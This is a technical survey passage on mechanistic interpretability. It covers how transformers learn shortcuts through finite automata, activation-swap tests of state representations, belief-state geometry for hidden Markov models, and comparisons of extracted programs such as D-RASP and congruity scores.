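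### Shortcuts through an automaton

Networks of the second kind do occur. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer with a few layers can follow an automaton through a long string, when one step per layer would require a layer for every symbol. They call a solution a *shortcut* if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

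One shortcut works for every finite automaton. It combines transition functions instead of tracking a state. For the three-state DFA for (01)*, the functions are:

| Starting state | After 0 | After 1 | After 01 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | A | A |
| B | C | A | C | C |
| C | C | C | C | C |

Applying the 0 column and then the 1 column gives the column for 01, and applying that column twice gives the one for 0101. A network can combine neighbouring symbols in one round, neighbouring pairs in the next, and so on, so two rounds are enough for four symbols and seven for a hundred. It can then find the state after 0101 by looking up the start state in the final column, without computing the state after 010.

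Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for many automata, whatever the input length. Parity takes one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the feed-forward part checks whether the sum is odd. The Grid languages take two layers, no matter how long the walker's row of squares is. The exceptions are automata whose transitions generate certain complicated groups, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. No fixed depth is enough for these automata at a reasonable width and precision unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

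To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu et al. in "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained GPT-2-type models of 1 to 16 layers to output an automaton's state at every position of random 100-symbol strings. For each of the 19 automata they tried, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new strings of the same kind. With at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, these models can't have used one layer per step. The researchers don't claim that the models use the constructions from their proofs. But in a model trained on the Grid automaton, which tracks a walker moving along a row, they found attention heads that locate the walker's last contact with either end, as one of those constructions does.

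Mistakes can also reveal a mechanism. On Parity, the transformers became less accurate when the share of 1s moved away from the one half seen in training, and they struggled with strings that had an unusual number of 1s, while a recurrent network stayed perfect. Unusual totals should cause trouble for a network that counts the 1s, but not for one that flips a bit at each 1. This evidence is purely behavioural, but an experimenter probably wouldn't have chosen those test strings without a mechanism in mind. Transformers don't always use shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the intermediate states and favoured attention to recent tokens, the models learned the step-by-step solution and remained accurate on longer strings.

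Wen and co-authors showed in 2023 that transformers can also solve bounded Dyck languages with many different attention patterns, all of which correspond to the same DFA. Later research has tried to identify which solution a particular language model uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Li and co-authors in which language models learned to combine a series of permutations into one. The models used one of two algorithms: an associative scan, which is the grouping method in the table above, or a heuristic based on parity that they then refined. Intermediate training tasks could push a model towards one or the other.

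### Swapping one state for another

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a surrogate's states by replacing the activation that supposedly represents one state with the activation for another, then checking whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts.

Suppose a transformer has learned (01)* and predicts at every position what may come next. On the string 0, the DFA is in state B. The experimenter runs the network on a second string, the *donor*, copies the vector at its last position in some layer, and pastes it into the same layer at the last position of the run on 0. The DFA predicts:

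| Donor | Donor's state | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | B | Only a 1 may follow, as before |
| 01 | A | A 0 may follow, or the string may end |
| 1 | C | Nothing may follow |

The first row is a control. If swapping vectors between two strings in the same state changes the output, the vectors carry information that the network uses and the DFA lacks.

These swaps test whether the output depends on the state, but not whether the network uses one state to find the next. To test that, the experimenter pastes in the vector from 01 and then gives the network one more symbol, a 1. The swap has supposedly put the network in state A, and a 1 leads from A to C, so the network should then permit neither another symbol nor the end of the string. But a network that uses a shortcut may work out the new state from its record of the symbols 0 and 1 in earlier layers, and would then still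 permit a 0 or the end of the string. Such a network represents the DFA's states but doesn't implement its transitions. The choice of layer also matters, because the last layer's output vectors aren't used at later positions, so a swap there can affect only the current output.

### Testing clusters of activations

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) applied tests like these to clusters of activations. The data came from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. Three versions had the same transitions but differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state. In the easy version, three of the states each emitted a characteristic symbol at least 72 percent of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any symbol more than 25 percent of the time. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version until they predicted almost as well as possible.

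X then grouped each network's activation vectors into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The numbers below are Kullback–Leibler divergences averaged over five networks, so lower means more similar.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered transitions | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Same, for untrained networks | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
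| Same, with cluster labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Change in output after a swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output after a swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from a chosen state's output, no swap | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Same, after pasting in that state's cluster average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Same, after pasting in a wrong cluster's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

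In the easy version, the transitions recovered from trained networks are accurate, but those from untrained networks are nearly as accurate. Even a random network's vectors reflect the symbols it has read, and in this version the symbols nearly determine the state. A transition table recovered from activations may therefore show little about what the network learned. Training clearly helped only in the medium version.

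The swaps are better evidence. Swapping between clusters changed the output 27 times as much as swapping within a cluster in the easy version, and 11 times as much in the medium version, so the clusters capture much of what the output depends on. But pasting in the right average removed only about three fifths of the distance from the target in the easy version. Part of the reason may be that the hidden state can't be inferred with certainty. Even an ideal observer identifies it correctly only 56 percent of the time, so a typical vector in a cluster probably represents a mixture of states. The last two clusters together also predicted the next one slightly better than the last cluster alone, which would not happen if each cluster were a complete state. X concludes that the results don't support literal discrete states in the networks. The pasting test also checked only the output at the same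 position, so the evidence for the transitions is only observational.

### Belief states

The best possible predictor for a hidden Markov model keeps a *belief state*, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. Since a hidden Markov model is a weighted automaton, its belief state is the automaton's vector after a prefix, rescaled to sum to one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has these beliefs about what comes next:

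| Symbols so far | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of these rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. After 01, for example, the symbol after next is certain to be 0. A PDFA needs separate states for these rows, and a network that predicts well must also distinguish them.

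Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the true belief states. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Using the map, they found a close copy of this pattern in the transformer's 64-dimensional vectors. The map also worked on inputs they had not used to fit it, and the pattern collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

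In a second process, every third symbol is the exclusive-or of two random bits. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. After the linear map, distances between the transformer's vectors correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the map worked only on the combined vectors from all layers, probably because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

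Of these two processes, only the second has an exact finite PDFA, which has 36 states. Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs with different predictions, so no finite PDFA reproduces it exactly, although a three-state weighted automaton does. A PDFA learner that merges similar predictions would still return a finite machine for a transformer trained on Mess3, but the machine's states would be artefacts of the chosen tolerance or intervals.

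A network can arrive at the right beliefs without updating them one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The attention layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, which is smaller for more distant symbols. In one of their models, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55, almost regardless of which symbols lie in between. In the exact update, by contrast, a symbol's effect depends on what the observer already believes. After a long run of one symbol, the exact belief in the matching hidden state is 0.82, while their formula for the sum of corrections gives 0.93. The vectors after attention therefore form a different fractal from the exact beliefs, and the feed-forward layer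 reshapes it into the right one. An automaton that steps from belief to belief would describe the final vectors correctly but misdescribe how the network computes them.

A successful linear map doesn't prove learning either. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which covers transformers trained on interacting processes, reports that a linear map reconstructed the beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. In X's experiments, maps fitted to trained networks had no reliable advantage over those fitted to untrained ones, and maps that used only the last four symbols did as well or better.

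### Inference algorithms in pretrained models

Pretrained language models can also predict sequences from a hidden Markov model they have never seen, if the prompt contains enough of the sequence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. They fitted linear maps from the activations to beliefs about the hidden state, using 1,000 positions near the end of each sequence, and tested the maps on 4,000 others. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of language model and process, and it was extremely low when they shuffled the beliefs. They also changed the part of the activations that the map uses. The predictions stayed about as good when they moved it to an appropriate belief, but became much worse when they moved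 it to an unrelated one.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a similar test on text closer to ordinary language, with an eight-state hidden variable. A linear map recovered the beliefs from the trained model, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's.

Dai and colleagues asked which algorithm produces such predictions. They compared 12 pretrained models with standard prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models and found that no single method matched the language models everywhere. They then looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. For each candidate algorithm they computed an intermediate result, such as its current belief, and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to it. They then paired sequences for which the algorithm's results differed, and pasted information from one run into the other in three ways:

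- They replaced the whole vector at one position in one layer.
- They replaced only the part in the directions along which the activations vary most.
- They made the smallest change that would cause the linear map to read the other sequence's result.

When the hidden states changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a linear map could easily read the true belief from the first three layers, but replacing even the whole vector there failed to steer the prediction. All three methods worked in later layers. The model presumably recomputes the information from other positions after the early layers, so the prediction doesn't depend on what the map reads there. A smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, was a more extreme case, since a linear map could read the true beliefs accurately but replacing whole vectors had no useful effect.

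Predictions based only on the last symbol were also easy to read from Qwen's activations. Pasting them into the activations had almost no effect when the symbols were noisy, but steered the model well when one symbol was nearly enough to identify the hidden state. Methods that apply learned weights to the last few symbols had the strongest overall effect of the candidate algorithms. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations of this kind rather than exact, step-by-step inference.

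That conclusion needs some caution because, for these methods, the researchers pasted in the method's own score for each possible next symbol as the intermediate result. Steering the output with these scores shows that the method predicts the model's behavior well, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes the scores in the same way. The evidence is more direct for a small transformer that Dai and colleagues trained on a single three-state process. Its attention gathered recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

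This seems to conflict with Balcells and colleagues' description of their models as approximating optimal Bayesian prediction, but the two studies may be compatible. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as an approximation that uses the last three to five symbols. A model can also compute a good approximate belief from a few recent symbols without ever updating an old belief, much as the one-layer transformers did on Mess3. One study may therefore describe what the model represents, and the other how it computes that representation.

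### Do extracted programs pass the test?

A DFA extracted with L* doesn't show where in the network to look for its states. A finished D-RASP program doesn't specify layers or heads either, but each of its attention lines comes from a particular head in the pruned network, so an experimenter can trace the line back to that head. Huang and colleagues also intervene on the network when they prune it, but this shows only that the remaining lines are enough to reproduce the predictions, not that each variable does what the program implies.

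A swap could test that. In the seven-line copying program, `a1` stores at each position the token just before it, and the program outputs whichever token has the current one stored beside it. On the input 1 3 4 2, an experimenter could exchange two of the stored values:

| Token | Stored in `a1` | Stored after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |

The program then predicts that the transformer will output 2 instead of 3 after a 1, and 3 instead of 2 after a 4. To replace token u with token w in `a1`, the experimenter uses the weights to compute VE(w − u) and adds it to the head's output, where V is the head's value matrix, E is the embedding matrix, and u and w are the tokens' one-hot vectors. If the transformer's outputs changed as predicted, that would be strong evidence that it copies in this way.

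Different programs can produce the same correct behaviour on a task. For copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, Huang and colleagues extracted one program that combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable at each position, and another that uses only attention. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP solutions to the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. For each solution, they produced 100 transformers that use its method with different weights and architectures. All 600 were more than 96 percent accurate, so the methods could hardly be distinguished by accuracy.

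Their *congruity* score compares internal vectors instead. The comparison uses a variant of the first network that works by the same method. It tests whether the first network's vectors are closer to the variant's or to the second network's, allowing for a linear transformation. The test is then repeated with the two networks swapped. If both networks use the same method, neither test should consistently favour the variant, and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. Networks with the same solution scored high. The average was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

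Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 with another family of language models, Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The score can therefore detect a difference in mechanism that comparing outputs would miss, but it doesn't identify either mechanism. Making the variants for GPT-2 and Pythia required knowing in advance which components the circuits don't use.

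The swap test also has a loophole, because it depends on a map between activations and the surrogate's variables. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and co-authors showing that, under mild assumptions, a network counts as implementing any algorithm for its task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The map therefore has to be simple or fixed before the test. X fixed the clusters on separate data, and Shai and colleagues allowed only linear maps. For a line of a D-RASP program that still has its original tables, the map comes from the transformer's own weights, so the experimenter can't adjust it.
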